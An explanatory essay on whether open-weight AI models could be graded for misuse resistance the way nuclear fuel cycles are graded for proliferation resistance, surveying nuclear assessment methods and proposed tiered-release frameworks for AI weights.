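# Whether open-weight AI models can be graded for misuse resistance as nuclear fuel cycles are

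## Fuel cycles, open model weights and the reason for comparing them

In nuclear engineering, proliferation resistance means the features of a nuclear energy system that make it harder for a state to use the system to acquire nuclear weapons. Engineers assess it for whole fuel cycles, the chains of industrial plants that turn uranium ore into electricity and then handle the used fuel, because some of those plants could also supply a weapons programme. They grade cycles by how attractive the materials would be to a weapon maker and how difficult, slow and costly the misuse would be.

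Artificial intelligence developers deciding whether to release a model's weights face a choice that resembles the choice of a fuel cycle. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. Such models are very useful to researchers and businesses, and might also be to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency also recommended building the capacity to monitor models and to act as they grow more capable, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. A government that takes this advice needs a way to tell which releases warrant concern. Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades, which raises the question of whether open-weight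 models can be graded for misuse resistance as fuel cycles are.

### From the mine to the repository

The fuel cycle begins with uranium ore. Miners dig it from pits and tunnels, or dissolve the uranium underground and bring it up through wells. A mill or processing plant then extracts the uranium as yellowcake, a powder of uranium oxide. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which are isotopes, forms of the element that differ slightly in weight. Fission, the splitting of atoms that heats a reactor, takes place mainly in uranium-235. Most reactors need fuel containing 3.5% to 5% uranium-235, according to Maden's *A guide: Uranium and the nuclear fuel cycle*. A conversion plant therefore turns the yellowcake into a gas, and an enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier. Another plant makes the enriched uranium into ceramic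 pellets and packs them into metal rods.

The fuel then spends several years in a reactor, where the heat of fission boils water to drive a turbine. Some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which also splits. Plutonium supplies about a third of the energy of a typical reactor, according to *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2010) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power. Spent fuel is hot and highly radioactive, so operators keep it under water and later, in some cases, in dry casks.

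Countries differ in how they handle spent fuel. In an open cycle, spent fuel counts as waste. In a closed cycle, a reprocessing plant chemically separates the uranium (about 96% of the spent fuel) and the plutonium (about 1%) from the remaining waste. Manufacturers then make new fuel from the uranium and plutonium. Both cycles leave some highly radioactive waste, which countries usually plan to bury deep in stable rock.

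Nuclear explosives, like reactors, run on fission and can use uranium-235 or plutonium. Maden gives 90% uranium-235 and above as the level for weapons, and notes that strict international controls exist to keep civilian enrichment plants from producing it. The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards terms (2022) sets a much lower formal threshold, 20%. It classes uranium at or above that level as "direct use material", meaning it could be used in an explosive without further enrichment. Nearly all plutonium is in the same class, even inside spent fuel, though extracting it from there takes more time and effort. Natural and low enriched uranium are "indirect use material".

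The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *Fact Sheet: The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021), says that every step from mining to reprocessing is part of peaceful nuclear power and that no step by itself signals an intent to build weapons. It considers enrichment and reprocessing the most threatening steps, because collecting enough fissile material is the hardest part of building a weapon and either technology could eventually provide it. Fuel cycles differ in how much they rely on these two steps, and engineers can grade them on that difference.

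### Resistance and risk

The IAEA published its definition of proliferation resistance in December 2002. As quoted by Scherer, Bojja and colleagues in *Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles*, proliferation resistance is the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that "impedes the diversion or undeclared production of ..." by states seeking nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, and undeclared production means making material without telling the inspectors. Under the definition, the degree of resistance results from a combination of technical design, ways of operating, institutional arrangements and nuclear safeguards.

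That combination consists of intrinsic features and extrinsic measures. Intrinsic features are barriers in the design or the material itself, as in a fuel cycle that never separates plutonium from spent fuel. Extrinsic measures are barriers that institutions add, such as treaties, export agreements, inspections and access controls. INPRO, the IAEA project whose assessment method Scherer and colleagues describe, treats both as essential and neither as sufficient alone.

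In practice, proliferation resistance has relied heavily on extrinsic measures. Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory (NNL, 2019) acknowledges in a position paper that designers did not build inherent resistance into current reactors and their fuel cycles, which in some instances depend on institutional measures to prevent diversion or theft. Better design could add a fairly modest amount of resistance. In *Building Proliferation-Resistance into the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Bragin, Carlson and Leslie of Australia's nuclear safeguards office argue that technical barriers reinforce institutional ones. They expect these barriers, at the least, to hinder and slow breakout, in which a state openly abandons its commitments and turns its civilian facilities to weapons.

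The definition covers only states. Specialists treat attempts by terrorist groups to steal nuclear material as a security matter and assess them separately. This restriction matters for any comparison with AI because the adversary in a proliferation resistance study is a government with engineers, industrial plants and years to work, while the adversary for an open-weight model could equally be a government, a criminal group or one person with a rented computer.

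Resistance is also different from risk. The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013), a study for two offices of the US Department of Energy, sets out the difference with the help of an equation that some analysts have proposed. The equation relates risk to three terms:

- L, the probability that a state will choose to pursue weapons along a particular pathway, a pathway being a sequence of steps from a civilian system to a weapon;
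- P, the probability that it will succeed along that pathway;
- C, the consequences of proliferation.

A full assessment would sum over every possible pathway, and a determined state may keep inventing new ones. Resistance affects both P, because barriers lower the chance of success, and L, because they may deter a state from trying. The rest depends on the country's motives, technical ability and access to technology. If two countries operate identical enrichment plants under identical inspection, but only one fears invasion by a neighbour, the plants are equally resistant but the risk differs.

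The boundary is less clear than that example suggests. Because the IAEA counts treaties and inspections toward resistance, two identical plants can differ in resistance if inspectors visit only one of them. Resistance therefore depends on both the system and the rules around it, and mainly leaves out the motive and skill of whoever is in charge. The committee behind the 2013 study deliberately declined to endorse any single definition of risk. It adds in the study's glossary, the National Academies' *Appendix E*, that people often misread "proliferation resistant" as "proliferation proof". No fuel cycle is proliferation proof, and the committee expected a highly motivated and technically capable state to overcome any barriers it met.

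In AI, resistance would describe how well a model, and any controls around it, withstand attempts to misuse it. Risk would also depend on who has the model, what they want, what they could already do without it, and how much damage the misuse would cause.

### What it means to release a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets these numbers, and for the leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement.

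Developers can give others different degrees of access to a model. Some keep it entirely to themselves. Others keep the weights on their own machines but let the public use the model through an app, let programmers send it requests from their own software, or let customers adapt it. Developers of open-weight models go further and publish the weights. Many people call these models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for fuller releases, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

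One of the main attractions of having a model's weights is being able to fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on new examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, and speakers of a minority language might adapt one that its developer trained mostly on English. Starting from a finished model saves these groups most of the cost of building one. But the same weights hold both the model's useful abilities and its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can erode that tendency, even by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises work by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

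A release is also permanent. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but people who already have copies can still use them and pass them on. The developer cannot repair those copies either. It can correct a flaw in a model it hosts for every user at once, but after a release it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can undo a release.

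In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported an estimate that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

### Two kinds of safeguards

The nuclear and AI fields use the word "safeguards" to mean nearly opposite things. Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons commits to accepting them on all its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards make it likely that somebody will notice if a government diverts material, and the prospect of early detection is supposed to deter the attempt, but they do not physically prevent it. The IAEA describes the result as credible assurance and does not offer absolute assurance.

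Model safeguards are meant to stop an AI model from helping with harm. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, and may add separate filters that screen what users type and what the model returns. These safeguards act directly on misuse and do not depend on an outside inspector. Someone running a downloaded copy can remove them without anyone else knowing.

In nuclear terms, safeguards are an extrinsic measure. A trained refusal looks more like an intrinsic feature because it is in the weights, but more training can undo it, whereas the physical properties of spent fuel do not depend on what its owner wants. Filters and usage monitoring on a company's own servers are closer to extrinsic measures, and the developer loses control of both when it publishes the weights.

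### Where the comparison comes from

Writers on AI have borrowed from nuclear history for years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and policy reports, kept the works that engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and sorted them by the problem they addressed.

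Some study the early years of the atomic age, when the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed and scientists argued over secrecy. Others adapt ideas about deterrence and non-proliferation to rivalry over AI. A large group proposes international institutions or treaties, often modelled on the IAEA, and a newer group draws lessons about risk management, oversight and liability from the regulation of nuclear power stations.

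When this literature compares materials, it usually compares uranium with computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium. Enrichment needs uranium and training needs advanced chips, and governments could regulate both inputs because they are difficult to produce. The comparison concerns how a model is made and is much less useful for a finished model that anyone can copy. Sastry and colleagues saw no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing weights.

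Hatz describes no work that grades model weights on the nuclear measures, and nobody appears to have published such a grading since. In *Executive Summary: The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Arguello applies non-proliferation ideas to open-weight models. That framework separates a system's reliability from the danger that people will misuse it, but it provides no scale of resistance to misuse. Existing proposals to grade open-weight models come from within AI policy.

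The comparison is useful even without a ready-made scheme. Hatz accepts critics' points that AI is general-purpose software, that private companies lead its development and that it changes quickly, but replies that much of the nuclear analogy's value does not depend on close similarity. The analogy can supply concepts precise enough to show where the two technologies differ. It can also supply warnings, since finding that a nuclear method would fail for AI is itself useful. Proliferation resistance provides such concepts in its developed vocabulary for barriers and misuse, and such warnings in its record of what went wrong when engineers tried to reduce them to a grade.

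Four views compete on how to judge the release of a model's weights. The first, found in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), is that release should be tied to graded tiers, with tighter access for more dangerous models. The second is that graders should assume somebody will remove the model's safeguards and grade what it can do without them, as OpenAI attempted in 2025 when it fine-tuned its own gpt-oss models for harm. The third is a marginal-risk test, which would grade only what a release adds to the dangers that existing models and other tools already pose. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) takes a similar approach, weighing the harms and benefits of release against those of controlled access. The fourth, which rests on the National Research Council's findings about fuel cycles, is that a single grade cannot settle the decision because it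 hides too much expert judgement and too much about the people who would hold the technology.

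## How nuclear engineers score a fuel cycle

Analysts who grade a fuel cycle first divide it into steps, such as enrichment, fuel storage and reprocessing. They choose a threat, for example a state that secretly takes material from its own power programme, and rate the barriers it would face at each step. A 2013 National Research Council study reviewed six methods and found the same general approach in all of them. The methods differ in which barriers they count and how they present the ratings. Some leave the ratings as words, while others convert them to numbers and combine them into one score.

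All six depend on expert judgement. Specialists study a plant's design and rate how hard it would be to misuse, because no instrument can measure this. Interpreting physical quantities also requires judgement. For instance, radiation from spent fuel helps protect it from theft, but experts disagree by a factor of five about how strong the radiation must be before an analyst can rely on it.

Attempts to compare fuel cycles go back to the 1970s, when two large studies came to different conclusions. A US review judged that the ordinary reactor cycle, in which operators store the spent fuel, resisted proliferation better than cycles that handle highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. An international review involving more than 60 countries and organisations found no single cycle inherently more resistant and expected institutions to matter more than technology. The Nuclear Energy Research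 Advisory Committee (NERAC), which advised the US Department of Energy, describes both reviews in *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2001). Most later methods grew out of that report.

### Barriers rated in words

The report came from a task force known as TOPS, short for the "technological opportunities" in its title. The sixteen members came from national laboratories, universities, industry and an environmental group, and included specialists from France and Japan. At their first meeting, in November 1999, they agreed that they needed metrics for proliferation resistance. But metrics were hard to develop and they had little time, so they settled for a list of qualitative attributes, as NERAC explains in an annex.

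TOPS lists eleven intrinsic barriers. Five are properties of the material: its isotopic make-up, chemical form, radiation, mass and bulk, and detectability. The other six are technical: how unsuitable a facility is for misuse, how hard it is to get into, how much material it holds, how visible a diversion would be, what skills the misuse requires, and how long it takes. Analysts go through the fuel cycle step by step and rate these barriers against one type of misuser at a time. Gaps in the resulting table show where inspections and treaties have to compensate.

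How much a barrier matters depends heavily on who is trying to get past it. NERAC rates the importance of all eleven barriers against four types of misuser, including these six:

| Barrier | Sophisticated state, openly | Sophisticated state, secretly | Unsophisticated state, secretly | Sub-national group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotopic make-up | moderate | low | moderate to high | high |
| Radiation | very low | low | moderate | high |
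| Unsuitability of the facility | moderate | moderate | high | very low |
| Mass of material available | moderate | moderate | high | high |
| Skills and knowledge | low | low | moderate | moderate |
| Time | very low | very low | moderate | high |

Most barriers matter more against weaker misusers, but the unsuitability of the facility is an exception. It matters a great deal against an unsophisticated state but hardly at all against a sub-national group, which would be more likely to steal material than to take over a plant. Analysts therefore can't rank barriers by importance until they specify the adversary. Nuclear analysts can fill in the column for one adversary at a time, but anyone grading an open-weight model would need all four columns.

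The task force gave its ratings in words. Nobody had estimated how much weight each attribute should carry, so the framework could not score or rank technologies, according to the NERAC annex. Analysts could compare two reactor systems on radiation, or on time, but could not combine the comparisons into an overall result. Their baseline was today's most common arrangement, a light-water reactor whose fuel is used only once, largely because its economics, safety and waste were already well documented.

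The final report gives a further reason for avoiding numbers. A barrier's effectiveness depends on the misuser's skill and motives, the material, and how a country uses the facility, all of which require judgement. The task force concluded that assigning a meaningful number to a technology considered on its own was not yet practicable.

A trial in Chicago in June 2000 was the framework's first practical test. Reactor developers volunteered, at short notice, to apply it to their own designs, which included light-water reactors with and without reprocessing, fast reactors, gas-cooled reactors and small modular units. Their results varied so much in completeness that the task force could not compare the systems. Most of the findings also repeated what specialists already believed, and NERAC admits that the trial did not clearly demonstrate the method's value.

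The exercise was more useful to designers. It drew attention to weak points such as waste repositories, where the radiation that protects spent fuel fades over several decades. It also showed that inspection works better if engineers plan for it early, for example by laying out a plant so that video cameras have a full view of every movement of fuel.

### From words to a single number

Analysts need weights to turn a table of ratings into a score. The National Research Council illustrates this with an imaginary "Fuel Cycle A" facing a sophisticated state that acts in secret. The table has fifteen rows for the steps from enrichment to waste disposal, ten columns for the barriers, and a rating of "low", "medium" or "high" in every cell. A further row gives each barrier a weight, such as 0.8 for the detectability of the material and 0.2 for time. In a simple weighted sum, detectability would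 count four times as much as time.

The study's committee filled in the table's values at random, so entries such as the "high" for time under reprocessing contain no information about real plants. In a real assessment, experts would supply the 150 ratings and the ten weights, and they would need a new table for every other fuel cycle or threat. A weighting function could then reduce each table to one number.

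TOPS had no such weights. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency was the first to use numbers, when it adapted the TOPS list for its fast-reactor programme and asked experts to score most of the barriers. It considered two threats, secret diversion by a state and theft by a smaller group, and reported a result for each barrier without combining the results.

French specialists went further with SAPRA, the Simplified Approach for Proliferation Resistance Assessment. Their working group brought together ministries, the nuclear safety institute, the atomic energy commission and the companies EDF and AREVA. SAPRA divides proliferation into four stages: diversion, transport, transformation and weapon-making. Experts score the attributes at each stage. Analysts then combine each stage's scores into one number, scaled to a maximum of 1, and can combine the stages into an overall figure.

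SAPRA also replaced the isotopic and chemical barriers with a broader attribute, "dangerousness", which includes hazards such as a chemical's reaction with water. The 2013 study is inconsistent about which threats SAPRA covers. Its main text lists only states, but an appendix from the National Research Council describes eight test cases from 2007, four of them involving theft by outsiders.

Texas A&M University's method uses multi-attribute utility analysis, a general technique for comparing options that differ in several respects. Each attribute has a utility function, a rule that converts its value into a contribution to resistance. The rule need not be proportional, so extra delay could add a lot to resistance when the misuse would otherwise be quick, but very little when it would already take decades. Weights then determine how much each attribute contributes to the total, which the university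 calls a "nuclear security measure". The total ranges from 0 for a completely vulnerable system to 1 for a proliferation-proof one.

The method has 14 attributes, more than SAPRA, partly because its developers wanted to separate attributes that depended on one another. When attributes overlap, a weighted total can count the same barrier twice. The method also follows material through the fuel cycle, so the score can change between the arrival of fresh fuel and the disposal of waste. It assumes that the host state's intent to proliferate is constant and as strong as possible, so two fuel cycles differ in score only because of their materials and facilities.

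Texas A&M later turned the technique into a computer program, PRAETOR. It takes 63 inputs covering intrinsic features and extrinsic measures, gives each a utility between 0 and 1, and combines the utilities into a single number, as *Proliferation Resistance Analysis and Evaluation Tool for Observed Risk (PRAETOR) Methodology Development* describes. The weights used to combine them came from a survey.

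*Determination of Relative Importance of Nonproliferation Factors* describes a survey of this kind. It asked 33 people how important they considered each of 62 factors, grouped under four headings that closely match SAPRA's stages. Only a third of the respondents called themselves nonproliferation professionals; the others worked in related fields such as industrial engineering or policy analysis. Earlier work had weighted every attribute equally, which is also a judgement, though a less visible one. A score that uses the survey's weights depends on the opinions of a small group of people.

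A more elaborate formula does not remove that dependence. Cleary, Rexroth and colleagues (2007), developers from Sandia National Laboratories, AREVA and Texas A&M, acknowledged this in *Strengthening the Foundations of Proliferation Assessment Tools*, where they reported "limited success" in quantifying proliferation resistance.

### Starting from the threat

The Generation IV International Forum, a partnership of countries developing six new types of reactor, published its *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* in 2011. The forum's working group on proliferation began in December 2002, published its first full method in 2006 and tested it on a hypothetical fast reactor with its own fuel plants. The 2011 manual is the sixth revision, and the group still used it when it later assessed the six designs. The National Research Council counts the method among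 the more developed ones.

An assessment covers the threats, the system's response to them and the outcomes. A threat consists of an actor and a strategy. When analysts assess proliferation resistance, the actor is always the state that hosts the nuclear system, and they specify its aims and technical abilities. Its strategy might be to secretly or openly divert declared material or misuse declared plants, or to copy the technology in an undeclared plant. Theft and sabotage by outsiders come under "physical protection", which has its own three measures.

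The method evaluates how the system would respond if any of these threats arose, without estimating how likely they are. The forum's analysts try to identify which pathways a state would find most attractive, but not whether it would want weapons at all, so they leave out most of the term L in the equation for proliferation risk.

To work out how a nuclear system would respond, analysts divide it into elements, such as a plant or a transport link. They identify what a state might target in each element and build pathways around those targets. A pathway runs from acquiring material, through processing it, to making a weapon, although most assessments do not examine the last stage in detail. Analysts then split each pathway into segments and estimate how much resistance each segment would offer.

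Assessment can start when a reactor is little more than a flow diagram. Early assessments use a few broad segments and rely heavily on expert judgement. As the design becomes more detailed, analysts break the segments down further, and the number of possible pathways can grow very quickly. They then have to choose a representative set without leaving out a credible pathway. The results omit any pathway that nobody thought of, however careful the other estimates are.

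### Six measures and their bins

The Generation IV International Forum uses six measures to describe a pathway:

- Technical difficulty is the probability that the state will fail for technical reasons.
- Cost is the money and staff needed, as a share of the state's annual military budget.
- Time is the minimum needed to overcome the barriers, usually counted from the state's first action.
- Fissile material type is a ranking of the material at the end of the pathway by how useful it would be in an explosive.
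- Detection probability is the chance that nuclear safeguards will reveal the attempt.
- Detection resource efficiency is the amount of energy production that inspectors can cover for each day of work.

The first four depend mainly on intrinsic features, while detection also depends on extrinsic measures, because even a very transparent plant needs inspectors.

For each measure, analysts estimate a value and place it in one of five bins. Every bin carries a label from "very low" to "very high", and a higher label always means more resistance. The manual offers these example bins for four of the measures:

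| Label | Technical difficulty (chance of failure) | Cost (share of military budget) | Time | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–5% | 0–5% | 0–3 months | 0–5% |
| Low | 5–25% | 5–25% | 3 months–1 year | 5–25% |
| Medium | 25–75% | 25–75% | 1–10 years | 25–75% |
| High | 75–95% | 75–100% | 10–30 years | 75–95% |
| Very high | 95–100% | over 100% | over 30 years | 95–100% |

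Suppose analysts expect a pathway to take eighteen months. Its label for time is "medium", which covers any estimate between one and ten years, so a reader who saw only the label could not tell eighteen months from nine years.

For technical difficulty, the working group made the outer bins narrow because it wanted strict conditions for calling failure very likely or very unlikely. It made the middle bin the widest because uncertainty is usually greatest there.

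Several of the values depend on the state as much as on the technology. A country with a commercial enrichment industry would find some pathways easier than a country without one, and technical difficulty tends to fall as a state learns. The cost score also depends on the state. The manual suggests a military budget of around $2 billion a year for a state that has only reactors and $20 billion for one with a full fuel cycle, so the same annual spending would be ten times as large a share of the first state's budget. Analysts also spread the total cost over the length of the project, so a slow programme looks cheaper than a fast one with the same total.

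These scales would need rethinking for AI. A criminal group or a lone individual has no military budget, and any misuse that took less than three months would score "very low" for time, whether it took an afternoon or two months.

Once the segments have values, analysts combine them into a value for the pathway. Costs add up. So do times, except where the state can carry out two tasks in parallel. For detection, the manual gives a formula that assumes inspectors' chances in one segment are independent of their chances in another:

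P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

Here P is the probability that inspectors detect the attempt somewhere along the pathway, and P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities for the individual segments. The product on the right is the chance that every segment goes undetected, so adding a segment that inspectors have some chance of detecting raises P. Fissile material type applies to the pathway as a whole, so it needs no such calculation. The measures can affect one another, for example when a state that has decided on breakout hurries or changes its target.

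The working group warns that the labels show how one pathway compares with another and "should not be misinterpreted as value judgments" about a pathway or technology. A reactor is not moderately resistant just because one pathway takes eighteen months and is rated "medium" for time. The bins are examples, and analysts may choose others to suit the threat. The same eighteen months could therefore get different labels in two studies, so comparing labels across studies is risky unless the bins match.

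### Comparing pathways without a total

The forum does not combine the six measures into one score, because weighting them would build in strong assumptions about what a state wants. One government might accept almost any delay to avoid detection, while another might not care who finds out. Under the manual, analysts should not assume such a preference unless the description of the threat specifies it. The working group knew that others had combined such measures, and its review of earlier research goes back to a 1978 study in which Papazoglou and colleagues applied multi-attribute utility analysis to proliferation.

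Analysts compare the pathways with one another, measure by measure. The Generation IV International Forum gives an illustration with four imaginary pathways, three of which look like this:

| Measure | Pathway 1 | Pathway 2 | Pathway 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | low | low | very low |
| Cost | very low | very low | low |
| Time | very low | low | low to medium |
| Fissile material type | very low | very low | medium to high |
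| Detection probability | very low | very low to low | high to very high |
| Detection resource efficiency | low | low | medium to high |

Pathway 2 is at least as difficult for the state as pathway 1 on every measure, and it takes longer. A state that could follow either would have no reason to choose pathway 2, so analysts can rank it as inferior without weighting the measures. Pathway 4 is harder to rank because it is technically easier than pathway 1, but inspectors would be much more likely to notice it. A state's choice between pathways 1 and 4 would depend on how it weighs the risk of technical failure against the risk of discovery and the other disadvantages.

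The manual calls the pathways that remain after such comparisons the "efficient frontier". Ranking them against one another requires deciding how much one measure is worth in terms of another. Analysts present the results to designers and policymakers in tables or charts, with the uncertainties marked and the results for each threat kept separate. Designers can use the details to find and strengthen a weak segment, while policymakers are more likely to look at the few pathways that matter most.

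Grading open-weight models the way this method grades fuel cycles would produce a set of labels for each pathway under each threat. A government that wanted a yes or no on a release would still have to weigh those labels itself. SAPRA and PRAETOR would instead produce a single number, but only after their users had chosen the weightings.

### Attractiveness and required protection

Attractiveness is how much a would-be misuser would prefer a material or technology over the alternatives. The forum's measure of fissile material type gives lower labels to materials that a state would find more attractive. Highly enriched uranium is "very low", weapons-grade plutonium is "low", reactor-grade plutonium is "medium", plutonium degraded further by repeated recycling is "high", and low enriched uranium is "very high".

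The ranking reflects which materials a state seeking its first few weapons would probably prefer, not which materials are usable. The Generation IV International Forum stresses that the degraded plutonium, despite its "high" label, would still work in a nuclear explosive, so a policymaker would be wrong to take the label as a sign of safety.

The scale is coarse partly because the detailed reasons why one material suits weapons better than another are classified. The working group therefore published broad categories that conceal the reasoning. Designers without security clearance can use the method, but according to the manual, conclusions drawn from these categories are approximate. AI developers have a similar difficulty when they report how dangerous a model could be, since a full account of what it can do might help the people they are worried about.

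Other organisations divide the same materials differently. The IAEA bases the timing of inspections on its direct use and indirect use classes, with one month for direct use material that has not been in a reactor, three months for direct use material that has, and a year for indirect use material. The working group compared several such schemes but found that they matched only roughly, and it did not endorse the other schemes. It said the right values for its own scale were still being debated.

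The US Department of Energy bases physical protection on a material's attractiveness and quantity, giving the most protection to the types and quantities that somebody could exploit most effectively. Its table has five levels of attractiveness, from A for assembled weapons to E for the least attractive materials. An official uses the level and quantity to look up a category from I to IV. Weapons are in Category I and level E materials are in Category IV, whatever the amount. For levels B to D, the category depends on quantity, so a large stock of a less attractive material can be in the same category as a small stock of a more attractive one.

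A material's grade depends partly on the adversary, so the two official schemes treat spent fuel very differently. The US table puts it in Category IV because it is so radioactive, whereas the IAEA counts the plutonium inside it as direct use material. The US categories are for guarding material against thieves, who would struggle to handle spent fuel. The IAEA's classes are concerned with states, which might have the plants to process it.

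The US categories are the nearest nuclear equivalent to releasing AI models in tiers, because a material's grade determines how much protection it must have, whereas a proliferation resistance score doesn't automatically require anything. But the categories depend on continuing control of the material, and a developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights.

### Requirements and newer lists

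The IAEA's INPRO method is closer to a checklist. It compares a system with a standard instead of comparing pathways with one another as the forum's method does. It derives user requirements from basic principles and breaks each requirement into criteria. A criterion consists of an indicator, which an assessor can check, and an acceptance limit, which is the value the system has to meet. The assessor compares the two to judge whether the system satisfies the requirement.

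INPRO has five general user requirements for proliferation resistance, but the IAEA's 2008 guidance described the method as incomplete. The consultants had not agreed on the scales for some indicators or on all the acceptance limits. South Korea led an effort to add detailed metrics, but the IAEA had not adopted them when the National Research Council wrote in 2013. The Council's committee therefore left INPRO out of its comparison. By then, a project begun in February 2012 was trying to harmonise INPRO with the Generation IV method.

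PRO-AR&FC, a project on advanced reactors and their fuel cycles, continues the work on attributes. Its developers are starting, as TOPS did, with a list of intrinsic attributes. The next steps are a procedure for assigning values that other analysts could reproduce, then a way to interpret the results so that designers can improve a facility while its plans are still changing.

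## The case for tying release to graded tiers

Supporters of tiered release want an evaluator to grade an AI model before its developer publishes the weights. The grade would determine whether anyone, only approved users, or nobody could download the model, much as the US Department of Energy's categories determine how much protection a nuclear material gets.

Supporters say developers need not choose between open and closed release, because they can also give the weights only to vetted researchers or widen access in stages. Supporters would keep less capable models fully open and restrict only the most capable ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, argues that access should narrow as a model's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase, and should also depend on how safe the developer has shown it to be.

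They add that a safety test of the original model gives little information about the altered versions other people will make from it. A grade therefore has to account for what happens when somebody tampers with the weights.

### Three ways to set a tier

The loosest of three published schemes is in *Beyond the Binary*, which Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, finished in July 2025. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and document how to test models against them, with advice from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Evaluators would then test what a model can do in specific threat scenarios. One possible format is the UK's "safety case", a structured argument that links precise claims about a system's safety to the evidence for them.

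Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it under arrangements like UK Biobank's for medical data. Others could work with it in a sandbox, which would let them use it without handling its weights. A model that no such arrangement could make safe would stay unreleased.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out a more detailed procedure. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Their framework covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier. It asks developers to consider four things:

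- the deployment environment, meaning where people will use the model and under what oversight;
- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it;
- the enabling capability, meaning what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning it;
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society could withstand the harm and recover.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what that society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and unacceptable in one that does not. This is a problem for open weights because people in both countries can download them.

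Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. An open-weight release reaches all four groups, and they can help one another. A professional team might remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and an ordinary user would then only have to download it. A grade that assumed an unskilled user would therefore overstate the model's resistance to misuse.

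The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. Green means full release, with documentation and some monitoring afterwards. A model qualifies only if the risk would stay broadly acceptable even after someone fine-tuned it for harm. Yellow means a restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers, or through the developer's own servers while it considers publishing the weights. Red means the developer suspends the release because the model has crossed a "red line", an outcome that Tse and colleagues consider unacceptable in a field such as cyberattacks or biological threats. If a model turns out to be red after its release, it is too late to stop people from using it by withholding the weights, and hosting sites, defenders and governments have to respond.

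Toh and Jain name their tiers after what the models are for:

| Tier | Capability | Weights | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | deliberately limited | open | anyone, even anonymously |
| 2: AI for Exploration | substantial, but below the frontier | open or restricted | identity checks and usage rules that tighten as capability rises |
| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | at or near the frontier | not public | vetted organisations, with identities and use recorded |

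Regulators would assess a model on four axes and give it the highest tier that any axis indicates:

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Here T₁ is the tier for capability, T₂ for autonomy, T₃ for the consequences of failure in the field where people will use the model, and T₄ for its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Autonomy has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts (0) to one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment (4). A coding model might have Tier 2 capability but level 3 autonomy, meaning it can operate for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation. That autonomy pushes it towards Tier 3. The developer could not avoid this by declaring that the model was for education, because a modest purpose never lowers the tier.

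The rule does not need the weightings that nuclear methods such as SAPRA need, because a good result on one axis cannot make up for a bad result on another. Somebody must still decide what level of autonomy is as serious as a given level of capability. Autonomy is also hard to determine at release because, as Toh and Jain point out, anyone with the model's weights can build it into an agent, a program that lets it use tools and act for itself.

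### Counting resistance to tampering

Toh and Jain give tamper resistance the most direct role. If evaluators find that people can remove a model's safeguards, the model gets the narrowest access its tier permits, or moves up a tier until the developer provides better evidence. For a Tier 2 model, the narrowest access might still let registered users download the weights, whereas a move to Tier 3 would rule out public weights altogether. Toh and Jain do not explain how a regulator should choose between the two. Taken literally, the rule would also penalise small teaching models in Tier 1, although they accept that an altered version of such a model could do only limited harm.

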